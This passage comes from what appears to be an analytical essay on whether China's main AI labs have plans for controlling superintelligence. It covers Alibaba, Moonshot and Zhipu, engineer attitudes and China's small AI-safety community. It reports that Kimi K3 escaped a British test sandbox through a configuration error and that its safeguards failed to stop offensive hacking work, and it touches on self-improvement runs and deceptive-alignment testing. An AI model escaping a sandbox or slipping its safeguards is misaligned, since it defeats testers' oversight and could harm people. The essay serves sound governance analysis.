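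The pitch explains Wu's optimism on stage, but not why Alibaba has published no plan elsewhere. A company can be optimistic at a product launch and still publish its safety thresholds in a technical document that few customers will read. Anthropic warned of existential dangers in the prospectus it wrote to attract investors. The 33 cycles also suggest superintelligence is more than a slogan at Alibaba, since a month of automated training uses computing power the company could have rented out.

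### Safety that customers can buy

Another possibility is that Alibaba treats safety as a product feature. At an Alibaba Cloud forum in Shanghai in July 2026, the company showed sandboxes and security tools for agents alongside its databases and computing services. 赵 concluded in *阿里云WAIC论坛* that AI cloud providers now compete on security governance as well as model quality. Li Feifei, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, predicted that customers would soon pay for the results an agent delivers. The supplier would then lose money directly if its agent leaked data or wrecked a customer's system.

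The product explanation accounts well for the kind of safety work Alibaba does. A bank can install Qwen3Guard, and it will want an agent that does the task instead of faking it, so Alibaba has a commercial reason to study reward hacking too. But no customer pays Alibaba for a promise to stop training its own next model. The explanation therefore predicts useful tools for the models Alibaba sells, and much less work on what happens inside the company before a model is for sale, including the self-improvement runs.

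### Leaving it to the regulator

The Future of Life Institute attributes Alibaba's rating largely to Chinese regulation. It suspects that the company relies on the state, and says that deferring entirely to government guidance on highly advanced AI would amount to "complete passivity". But it uses the same words about DeepSeek and Zhipu, so the criticism is weak evidence about Alibaba in particular.

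Relying on the regulator would be reasonable if the regulator covered the risk, but the filing rules don't cover a model that spends a month retraining itself inside Alibaba. Xi's list of laws, monitoring and emergency response might still encourage a company to think that the state is handling the risk. However, Alibaba's precautions against misuse of Qwen4-Max suggest that it doesn't always wait for a binding requirement before acting.

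Of these three explanations, safety as a product feature probably fits Alibaba best, because it accounts for both what the company publishes and what it omits. Reliance on the regulator may still explain why little besides commercial incentives has shaped its approach to safety. A rule on internal development would help to distinguish between these two explanations. Alibaba helped draft both versions of the filing standard and has a security team to handle compliance, so if it has mainly been waiting for instructions, it should be able to produce a control plan fairly quickly once the state asks for one.

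## Moonshot and what its engineers told visitors

Eddie Wu was speaking to customers and investors, and Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks come from a fundraising meeting. Engineers have less to sell, so their informal comments may be a better guide to what people in the labs believe. From 26 April to 4 May 2026, a group of AI writers and researchers from the United States and Britain toured China's main labs and asked engineers for their views. The bluntest comments on superintelligence came from Moonshot.

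### Nine days in four cities

SAIL Media organised the trip, which was the writer Jasmine Sun's idea. The group went to Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen and met people at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax, 01.AI, Xiaomi and several robotics companies. Kevin Xu, one of the visitors, estimates in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood April 26* (2026) that they covered about 85% of the country's leading labs.

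Some meetings took place in large conference rooms, where the guests felt like foreign dignitaries, and others over pizza or in hotel lobbies. The meeting at Moonshot was one of the more relaxed. The company's co-founder Yang Zhilin likes rock music and every conference room is named after a band, so the visitors crowded into "Radiohead" to talk to a group of researchers, as Kai Williams recalls in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*.

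Alex Colville, who wrote the Lingua Sinica account, warns that his hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. The visitors generally met only a few people at each company and couldn't tell whether those people were typical. The Beijing News quoted an anonymous source who had met the group and called the trip a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

Many of the researchers were also very junior. Xu puts their average age in the mid-twenties and says many were doctoral students on internships of a year or two. The labs give these interns full access to data and computing power, but an intern might not know whether the founder has a plan for handling a dangerous model.

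The visitors' accounts are not independent either, because the writers sat in many of the same meetings and some read each other's drafts. Four accounts of the same attitude are therefore closer to one observation than to four.

### "Overrated"

Colville found that Moonshot had one of the most research-oriented cultures of the companies on the trip. But its technicians told the group that AI safety research was "overrated". They saw little need to spend time on the dangers of superintelligence in their own models, because Moonshot was so short of computing power. One of them said he worried more about AI's effect on the job market than about existential risk.

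Colville doesn't say how many people held this view or what question prompted the remark. It was probably sincere, though, because someone who wanted to please a group of British and American AI specialists would more likely have praised safety research than dismissed it. The remark is the most direct evidence from any of the four labs that the people who build the models don't find loss of control very worrying.

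Other visitors noticed something similar elsewhere. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that far fewer Chinese researchers than American ones had sophisticated opinions on the long-term social risks of AI, or wanted to influence them. Even brilliant people who spoke excellent English responded to philosophical questions with "simple confusion". Xu found few people who thought much about how their work would affect society.

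A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs replied to Lambert's article that building superintelligence requires people mature enough to take responsibility for it, and that a pure engineering mindset often overwhelms such concerns. The reader also thought Lambert had underestimated the rivalry between Chinese labs, perhaps because nobody wanted to show it to a visitor. Nobody can verify who wrote the comment, but if engineers did hide their rivalries from guests for nine days, they could presumably have hidden worries about superintelligence as well.

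### AGI as the ability to do human work

When the visitors asked researchers to define AGI, several at different labs gave Xu the same answer: "AGI is when the AI can replace me!" They said it cheerfully and seemed curious whether anyone could build a machine more capable than its maker. The Moonshot technician who worried about jobs defined AGI as the point when AI could do his job as well as he could.

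Graylin and colleagues came across the same definition at the Shanghai conference that July. Chinese labs contrasted it with the idea of a conscious or godlike system and treated AGI as one long-term goal among several. Graylin suspects this difference contributes to misunderstandings between Chinese practitioners and some Americans.

The definition is less modest than it sounds, because these researchers' job is to build AI. A system that could replace a Moonshot researcher could also start on the recursive self-improvement that Wu and Liang hope for. AGI as the engineers define it would therefore make the control problem more urgent.

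The writer Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, doubts that the researchers' answer about replacing themselves tells foreigners much. Her *Mandate of AI* notes that Yang Zhilin and Liang Wenfeng are on record as aiming for AGI, yet the researchers the group met all gave this same modest answer. She calls this "the wisdom of what not to say". Researchers risk little by predicting their own redundancy to Westerners who may write everything down.

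The identical wording could also be an in-joke, used as a stock answer by people tired of the question. Xu heard several in-jokes, including a Moonshot researcher's half-serious definition of AGI as the "friends you make along the way".

### Why the engineers leave the question to others

The visitors agree much more on what they saw than on the reasons for it. Lambert first attributed the researchers' reluctance to humility. On 7 May he corrected his article to say that they had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. Afra also rejects temperament as the explanation. Like Yaqiu Wang, she thinks the state decides what AI is for, which leaves questions about inequality, jobs and human meaning to officials and state-funded academics.

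The researchers told Xu that AI should be safe, and that their government could and should make sure of it. He adds that an American engineer who worries about AI can lobby lawmakers or go on a podcast, while rank-and-file researchers in China have no comparable way to act on their worries. Colville puts more weight on commercial competition, which was intense at the time. *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026) reports that five labs released new models in a single week around the start of the trip.

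If Xu is right, the engineers have delegated the problem and seldom think about it, whereas Afra's explanation allows that some think about it a good deal but think it unwise to say so. The "overrated" remark slightly favours Xu, because an engineer who only wanted to avoid a delicate subject could have said it was a matter for the government. Under either explanation, few engineers are likely to be pressing their employers for a control plan.

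### An in-house framework for agents

The engineers did take some kinds of safety seriously. One developer, who was responsible for training a company's agents, told the visitors that the main challenge was preventing the agents from hacking websites. The team had written its own internal safety framework, drawing partly on the work of METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own. Colville does not name the company, so it may or may not be Moonshot.

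The framework is an example of safety work that a lab has done but not published, so a count of public documents would have missed it. It also predates the state's rules on the subject. Colville says that technicians had already been working on the problem for months when the CAC issued its policy on agents after the trip.

An internal framework for today's agents may contain nothing about superintelligence, but a team that wants to stop an agent from breaking into websites has to decide what the agent may access, how to notice when it misbehaves and who can stop it. A plan for much more capable systems would require the same decisions, so Moonshot might be closer to having one than its public silence suggests.

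### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, less than three months after the visit. It published the weights on 27 July and gave the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) had reported 2.7 trillion at the launch and called K3 the largest open-weight language model available.

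K3 came close to the best American models on several popular tests. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes it as very near the frontier at release. K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one test and second to Claude Fable 5 on another, which measures how well agents do office work. Moonshot conceded in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's overall performance trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios cautioned in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 did real work.

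The gap was wider in some fields. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model's hacking skills for their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was far behind the leading American models but ahead of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It also lagged in mathematics.

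Lv writes that Moonshot published the weights with a detailed technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure, including one called AgentEnv, but lists no separate safety report. The best-known safety findings on K3 come from outsiders. The two government institutes found that its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or attempting other offensive work. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the institutes ran only some of their tests because of how they had to host the model, so their overall estimate of its ability is less certain than usual.

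The institutes wrote their assessment before Moonshot released the weights, and the company kept to its timetable. That was not necessarily reckless, since much stronger hacking models already existed. But those models were closed, so their developers could restrict access to them, and Moonshot would lose that option once it released the weights. The security firm Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was substantially more reliable over long attacks than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before. K3 kept track of what it had done and recovered when an approach failed.

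The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that when K3 escaped the British sandbox in August, it exploited a configuration mistake to reach the internet and did no direct harm. This is a weak source because it is an AI-generated summary. The mistake was partly the testers' fault, but it also made the test realistic, because people who download K3 will misconfigure their sandboxes too.

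### Does a shortage of chips justify waiting?

The shortage is real. Williams cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. Xu writes that one group of researchers was astonished when the visitors told them roughly how many chips OpenAI has per researcher. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. According to Graylin's co-author Paul Triolo, Moonshot has allegedly used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in South-East Asia, which would ease its shortage but not end it.

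Moonshot's technicians could have meant that their models were too weak to be dangerous, or that they couldn't spare the chips to study the danger. K3 makes the first claim much harder to defend. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) reports that K3 scored 157.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, compared with 146.0 for the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking. K3 was ahead of every DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM model on the same list. By November, its successor, K3.1 Pro, had scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of agent tasks in Moonshot's own tests, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

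One could defend the technicians by arguing that the frontier is itself a long way from superintelligence, so being near the frontier doesn't show that a lab is near superintelligence. That may be right, but the argument no longer depends on computing power, because it applies equally to OpenAI, which has plenty of chips.

A better defence is that a lab that follows others gets a warning. Afra cites a rough estimate from the research group Epoch that the United States was about seven months ahead, and Lambert puts the usual gap at three to nine months. If an American developer ran into serious trouble with a model, Moonshot would have some time to learn from it before its own models were as capable. But the Americans would have to notice the trouble and publish what they learned, and Moonshot, starting from nothing, would have only about seven months to use it.

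The number of chips is also a poor guide to what Moonshot will build next. The company claims that K3's architecture gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Even if that is exaggerated, Chinese labs have worked hard to reduce their dependence on computing power, so they can't easily rely on a chip shortage to keep their models harmless.

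Open weights weaken the argument further. Anyone with enough hardware can download K3 and continue training it, and Moonshot's chip shortage doesn't limit them. K3's licence imposes some conditions, but the ones TechInformed describes concern commercial agreements and branding.

The claim that Moonshot can't spare the chips is more plausible. Testing whether a model deceives its supervisors means running it many thousands of times, and K3 is expensive to run. But Xu reports that some Chinese labs devote three-fifths of their computing power to research and others about half, and a lab could use a small share of that for these tests. Much of a control plan, such as choosing thresholds and deciding who can halt a training run, needs hardly any chips. Moonshot passed US$1 billion in annual recurring revenue in August, according to Mint, and could afford a few people to do this work.

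The compute argument is therefore a decent reason for Moonshot to do less safety research than its American rivals, but it hardly justifies having no plan.

### A limit on hacking

Moonshot's conduct in the autumn also suggests that chips were not the main obstacle. It removed cyber material from both K3.1 Pro's training data and the exercises used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. It also built and tested an unfiltered version for comparison, which must have taken some computing power that the company could have used to improve the model.

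Moonshot has also said it aims not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This rule resembles one line of a frontier safety framework. It contrasts sharply with the "overrated" remark from the technicians in the Radiohead room, but they were talking about superintelligence and may have had no say in the release policy.

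The rule is loose, since Moonshot calls it an aim and it covers the release of weights but not what the company does with a model internally. No outsider has verified the test results, and even these show that K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than its predecessor. The limit also rises whenever a rival builds a stronger hacking model, so Moonshot can then release a more dangerous one and still be within its rule. K3 was also acceptable by that standard, even though its safeguards failed to stop offensive work.

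A moving limit makes some sense for hacking, because defenders can use the strongest models to fix software before weaker ones become freely available. It would not work for loss of control, because a model that nobody can shut down is no safer when a competitor has a more capable one.

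## China's small existential-risk community

In America and Britain, people who feared that AI could cause human extinction were discussing the risk years before the current labs existed, and some of them later founded, funded or joined those labs. China has far fewer such people. Its labs may say nothing on the subject because hardly any of their staff, critics or funders ask them to. The Moonshot technicians who called safety research "overrated", for example, are unlikely to press their employer for a plan to control superintelligence.

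### How the ideas reached Western labs

LessWrong, a website that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, gave people a place to argue about superintelligence when most computer scientists ignored it. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations and careers can do the most good, brought money and recruits. Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who worries about human extinction, was an early investor. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, pledged US$30 million to OpenAI in 2017. In 2021, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round.

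Several people in this community already worked at the labs, so they didn't have to lobby from outside. They also helped start the AI race that worried them, so a lab with ties to the community won't necessarily be cautious.

The network now offers paid careers. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* says a young Western researcher can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither the US government nor a frontier lab considers important. It estimates that Western philanthropists spend US$250 million to US$600 million a year on AI safety.

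### A LessWrong account from 2023

In April 2023 Lao Mein, a Chinese user of LessWrong, looked for a similar network in China and found almost nothing. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023) describes Chinese forums on AI safety and effective altruism whose members were mostly expatriates or people living abroad. Most posts were in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. Only one group, Anyuan (安远), known in English as Concordia AI, seemed significant, and it was only trying to attract people to the field. Only one team did technical alignment research, and its founder funded it entirely himself.

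A second post in May, *AI Safety in China: Part 2* (2023), guesses that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates, and that fewer than 10 worked on technical alignment.

These are one person's impressions, and a commenter complained that the first post had almost no evidence. Another commenter said that their recent interview about AI safety with a Chinese magazine drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments.

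Lao Mein didn't think Chinese people found AI risk absurd. Colleagues who heard about it usually said it sounded interesting and that they might change jobs if a company working on it paid well, then shrugged and went back to work. Lao Mein thought effective altruism was a "toxic brand" in China because many people there consider it naive to volunteer, give to charity or want to change the world. Lao Mein recommended hiring researchers at generous salaries instead.

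### Little money and few jobs

In autumn 2026, a ChinaTalk essay similarly concluded that worrying about AI in China is "more of a hobby". While living in Beijing, its writer met plenty of talented people who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time. But graduates who care about the risk eventually have to find a "real" job, unless they get one of a handful of positions or a place on an underfunded doctoral programme.

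China has 539 billionaires, and one or two of them could fund a sizeable existential-risk field. But the Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly support causes that the state already considers useful. In 2023, 37% of donations went to health and 25% to education. Companies gave 77% of the total, whereas in the United States individuals gave 67%. A wealthy individual is therefore less likely to fund superintelligence safety out of personal concern in China than in the United States.

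Foreign money can't easily fill the gap. A second 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese non-profits had received 80% to 90% of their funding from abroad before the law, and about the same share from domestic sources in the years after it.

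Chinese charities received about US$21 billion in 2023, compared with US$557 billion in the United States. ChinaTalk's estimate of Western spending on AI safety equals roughly 0.04% to 0.11% of the American total. The same share of Chinese giving would be about US$9 million to US$23 million a year. The comparison is crude, since some of the Western donors aren't American, but even the lower figure would pay about 90 good graduates the US$100,000 that Lao Mein thought they could command. Yet ChinaTalk finds that independent groups have "basically no money". The small size of Chinese philanthropy therefore explains only part of the shortage, and the rules on what donors may support probably explain much of the rest.

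The state funds most of the existing safety work. The main institutions doing this work include CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research body. All three have other responsibilities, and the last two train their own models. State-backed researchers also tend to share the state's priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

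### Concordia AI

Concordia AI has grown a good deal since Lao Mein described it. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, is based in Beijing. Concordia has written a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the International AI Safety Report 2025, a survey of the evidence on AI risks led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

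On 14 July 2026 Concordia AI released the latest edition of its report *State of AI Safety in China*, with an interactive website. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that month, it held a forum on frontier and agentic AI whose speakers included Bengio and two of China's most senior figures in the field, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen. It also launched a new version of its risk monitor website, which rates models from Chinese and foreign developers.

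The monitor plots the capability of 47 frontier models against their safety in five areas, including loss of control, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast about the AI writer Nathan Labenz's 2026 visit. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Concordia AI's ratings put mild public pressure on labs. If a lab scores badly on loss of control, it and its competitors can see the score on a public website. According to the podcast notes, Concordia AI publishes the ratings in Chinese and English "without apparent difficulty", so the authorities evidently tolerate an independent group that compares developers on this risk. But a rating exerts less pressure than a campaign or a lawsuit would, and a lab can improve its score without publishing a plan.

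### A safety institute that faces outwards

The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, BAAI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

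Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time staff. In June 2025 the Chinese association appeared to have no budget or staff of its own. Its website was only in English and listed Tsinghua's address and telephone number. The association's main function was to represent China abroad, and it showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models, though some of its members test models themselves. It did host the first plenary session on AI safety at the Shanghai conference that July, according to Concordia AI.

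The English version of the document that the association presented in Paris calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version also mentions existential risks (生存性风险) but asks only for early warning (预警), not thresholds. The association's name also puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government supported the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, although they think its leading members are genuinely worried about catastrophe.

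The association's members are universities, state-backed research centres and bodies under the industry ministry, and none of the four labs belongs to it. It could influence the labs by advising the government, but it has no obvious way to ask them directly for a plan.

### The academics who do speak

Several of China's most senior AI scientists and policy experts discuss loss of control in public. Singer and colleagues profile three of the people below. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the Substack newsletter Logogram, covers the other three.

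| Person | Position | Statement or action |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Turing Award winner; heads Tsinghua's College of AI | Helps to convene dialogues at which Chinese and Western scientists warn of existential risk |
| Xue Lan | Heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua; advises the State Council | Co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on an irreversible loss of human control |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; directs an AI safety institute in Beijing | Signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
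| Zhou Bowen | Directs Shanghai AI Laboratory | Argues that safety should advance as fast as capability |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairs BAAI | Signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models |
| Zhang Bo | Heads an AI institute at Tsinghua | Said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary |

Yao has used the strongest language. At the 2024 Shanghai conference he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people, and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". According to Colville's *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (2026), Zeng told the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, in January 2026 that existing safety methods would probably fail on a superintelligent AI and that countries should slow the race to build one.

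The Logogram essay, which covers Huang, Zhou and Zhang, argues that these warnings are not just for foreigners, since most of its sources are in Chinese and many are speeches to audiences in China. It is more critical of the substance of the scientists' views, which seem to have been tested little in open debate. Huang, for example, supported the pause but later compared capability to a spear and said people should build stronger shields rather than blunt it. He has also called for investment in responding to risks to match the passion for development, yet BAAI has produced little safety research. Zhang's warnings may be sincere, but he is also chief scientist at a company that sells AI security.

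The academics are so prominent that the labs have very likely heard of the problem. Tsinghua's Yao Class, an elite computer science course named after Yao, supplies talent to some of China's leading AI start-ups, and Zhipu came out of Tsinghua. A young engineer at one of the four labs may well have studied under someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity.

But in the statements above, the academics address humanity, other countries or scientists in general, and none of them asks a particular Chinese company how it would control its own models. Their most useful contacts are in government. Singer and colleagues think the group behind the association may have influenced China's leaders, who warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" at a Politburo session on AI in April 2025 and called for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. An adviser who can reach the State Council has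 little reason to criticize DeepSeek publicly. This may be why so many official documents mention loss of control while the companies say almost nothing about it.

### More papers but little pressure

China's technical research on AI safety has grown quickly. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an earlier edition of Concordia AI's report, counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months and identified 11 key research groups. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) puts Concordia AI's count at about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Output nearly quadrupled in about two years if these counts are comparable, but a single month can be unusual and Concordia AI may have widened its search.

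Lao Mein's guess of fewer than ten technical researchers is therefore badly out of date. Having more researchers does not necessarily put more pressure on the labs, because they can publish a paper on how models deceive users without asking DeepSeek what it will do if its own model does so. Most of the research groups are at universities, and their members may want jobs at the labs later.

Yaqiu Wang argues that AI companies face little public pressure in China because the government has dismantled the organisations through which worried citizens could exert it. In the United States, digital rights groups, labour organisations, parents and local campaigners put pressure on AI companies, and some of them sue. Since 2012, the Chinese government has crushed independent non-governmental groups, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at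 Tsinghua, warned that a proposed national cyber identification system would expand the state's control over citizens, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account.

Wang writes about criticism of AI in general, and most of her examples concern state surveillance. Her argument applies less directly to superintelligence, because Lao lost her account for criticising a government project, while Zeng was able to use the Party's own newspaper to call for a slower race.

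The limits on criticism seem to depend on who is asking whom to slow down. Zeng recommended following Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September 2026, the foreign ministry dismissed the idea and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, technology analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. A Chinese critic can apparently say that humanity should be careful with superintelligence, but demanding that Alibaba stop its self-improvement runs would come close to calling China's progress the problem.

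The remaining source of pressure is employees, who don't need a campaign group or a newspaper to ask for a plan. They could ask in a meeting without outsiders knowing. However, many Chinese labs have no whistleblower policy, as Colville notes, so an employee whose managers ignored the question would have nowhere safe to take it. It is also unclear whether anyone at the four labs signed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. A signature would be evidence of concern among staff, because an engineer could sign without speaking for the company.

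### Does a thin community cause the silence?

American labs all face the same newspapers, courts and campaign groups, so comparing them is a rough way to separate the influence of outside critics from that of people inside the labs. According to the notes to Labenz's podcast, OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead over China in model safety. Both received early money from people who worried about extinction, and Anthropic's founders shared that worry. If outside criticism were enough, the other American labs should have done about as well.

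Google's DeepMind doesn't fully fit the pattern. It has roots in the same network, but its Gemini models are easier to trick into breaking their rules than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The comparison also measures how models behave, while the question in China is why companies publish so little. Still, it suggests that founders and staff who worry about existential risk matter more than critics do, and China's labs lacked such people at the start. DeepSeek began in 2023, the year Lao Mein guessed that at most 20 people in the country worked on AI safety. Even if all of them had wanted to join a frontier lab, they would have been too few to shape several companies.

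China's political system may also explain both the small community and the labs' silence, since it limits independent groups and leads company founders to leave large questions to the state. If that were the whole explanation, more safety researchers would make little difference to the labs. There is some evidence for this, since the number of papers grew rapidly after early 2024, yet the Future of Life Institute still found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Zhipu in mid-2026. But two years is a short time for students to graduate, join a lab and become senior enough to change its policy.

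Few people inside the labs seem interested in existential risk. The lack of careers in the field explains this better than political limits do, since engineers don't need permission to worry. Lao Mein's colleagues were willing to consider the work if somebody paid for it, and the labs are among the few organisations in China that could pay well. By not hiring people to work on loss of control, the labs help keep the community small, so few people who would ask for a plan come to work at the labs.

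Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, a large developer outside the four labs, has a new safety department. If the department hires people to study loss of control, some of China's graduates will be able to work on the subject as a "real" job, and ByteDance will have employees with a professional reason to ask what the company's plan is.

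## Zhipu, the lab that says most

Zhipu hasn't published a plan for controlling superintelligence, but the Future of Life Institute considers it more transparent than its Chinese peers. Zhipu signed an international safety pledge in 2024, described its business risks to investors before it listed in Hong Kong, and answered a questionnaire that explicitly covered controlling AGI. In August 2026 it held back a model's weights for about two weeks, citing safety. All four labs have the same regulator, so Zhipu's record helps test how far regulation determines what a lab says.

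### The promise made in Seoul

Zhipu and 15 other companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, according to SCMP's *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks before the French summit in February 2025. Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the list for almost nine months, until the British government added MiniMax and 01.AI on 7 February, as MLex (2025) reported. The summit opened three days later, so those two companies had little time to write their frameworks unless they had prepared them in advance.

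Zhipu missed the deadline despite having plenty of time. More than a year later, it chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. This answer contradicts the Institute's own table of November 2025, but is presumably correct because it came from Zhipu itself.

According to *AI Frontiers*, MiniMax and 01.AI had not kept the promise by 2025 either. Companies outside China have also been slow. The French developer Mistral signed the commitments too, and in July 2026 the Institute was still urging it to publish a full framework.

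Zhipu has state backers, and it signed a text about severe dangers from its own products at a summit that two foreign governments hosted. No public penalty followed, and the company listed in Hong Kong about 20 months later. DeepSeek and Alibaba could therefore probably have signed without angering Beijing, although their executives couldn't have been sure of that in 2024.

A month before the deadline, the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations* attributes the listing to alleged military ties, which Zhipu denies. Zhipu went on answering foreign questions about safety afterwards, so it doesn't seem to have lost interest in the subject altogether, though the listing might have made it less interested in a promise it had made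 alongside American competitors.

### The prospectus

A company can usually leave an awkward subject off its website without trouble, but investors who lose money can sue over a false statement or serious omission in its prospectus, and directors may be personally liable. Lawyers therefore tend to include any risk that might later matter, even one the company would never raise in a product launch.

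The same liability discourages promises. If Zhipu told investors that it would halt training at a certain threshold and then kept training, they would have grounds to sue. A prospectus is therefore a better source on a company's worries than on its plans.

Zhipu's listing raised about HK$4.35 billion. Conventus Law calls it the world's first by a large AI model developer and gives AGI as Zhipu's ultimate goal. Zhipu planned to spend about 70% of the net proceeds on research into general-purpose models and divide the rest among its model-hosting platform, business partnerships and general expenses. The 70% would presumably fund any safety research.

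If The Biggish's headline is accurate, the regulatory risk in Zhipu's prospectus is the burden of complying with six Chinese AI regulations, which could cost the company money soon. *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, an essay on the two companies' prospectuses, counts 96 appearances of the abbreviation for "model as a service" in Zhipu's. MiniMax instead had a range of consumer products to describe, including "companion" apps, according to the brokerage KGI (2026). The two companies therefore have different safety problems to explain to investors. A chatbot that makes lonely users dependent on it is a serious risk for MiniMax but a minor one for Zhipu, which installs models for government offices.

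Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* describes the two companies' disclosures as a new way to see how Chinese developers talk about safety. Months after the prospectus, Zhipu told the Institute that it had published no safety framework, so it evidently doesn't regard anything in the prospectus as one. If the prospectus warns about loss of control, as Anthropic's does about existential dangers, that would show that Zhipu's lawyers had considered the risk, but it would be weaker evidence that its engineers had.

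Zhipu has been more specific with shareholders about what AGI is worth. It trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas, and in its results for 2025 Knowledge Atlas offered a formula:

AGI commercial value = upper bound of intelligence × token consumption scale

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes and customers pay for. Under this formula, the intelligence of the best model determines what Zhipu can charge, and the number of tokens determines how much it sells. The formula has no term for whether anyone can control the model. A results announcement wouldn't be expected to include a control plan, but the formula resembles Eddie Wu's speeches at Alibaba, in which more intelligence meant a bigger market.

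### What Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute

Unlike a prospectus, the Institute's questionnaire covered subjects that a company could otherwise avoid and offered fixed answers. The Institute also said it would publish the responses in full, so if a company skipped a question, readers would see the gap next to its competitors' answers. An employee could complete the questionnaire in an afternoon, whereas a published framework might need board approval.

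That convenience makes the answers less reliable. Zhipu faces no obvious legal penalty for exaggerating, and no outsider is known to have verified what it reported.

| Subject | Zhipu's own account | What remains unknown or uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for keeping AGI controllable | Exists internally | Its contents |
| Safety team | A "Safety Center" with at least ten technical staff, for immediate product safety | Who, if anyone, works on more distant risks |
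| Outside testing before release | None commissioned | How an outsider would rate the model |
| Training a model for dangerous tasks to test it | Done for deceptive alignment or autonomy | The method and the results |
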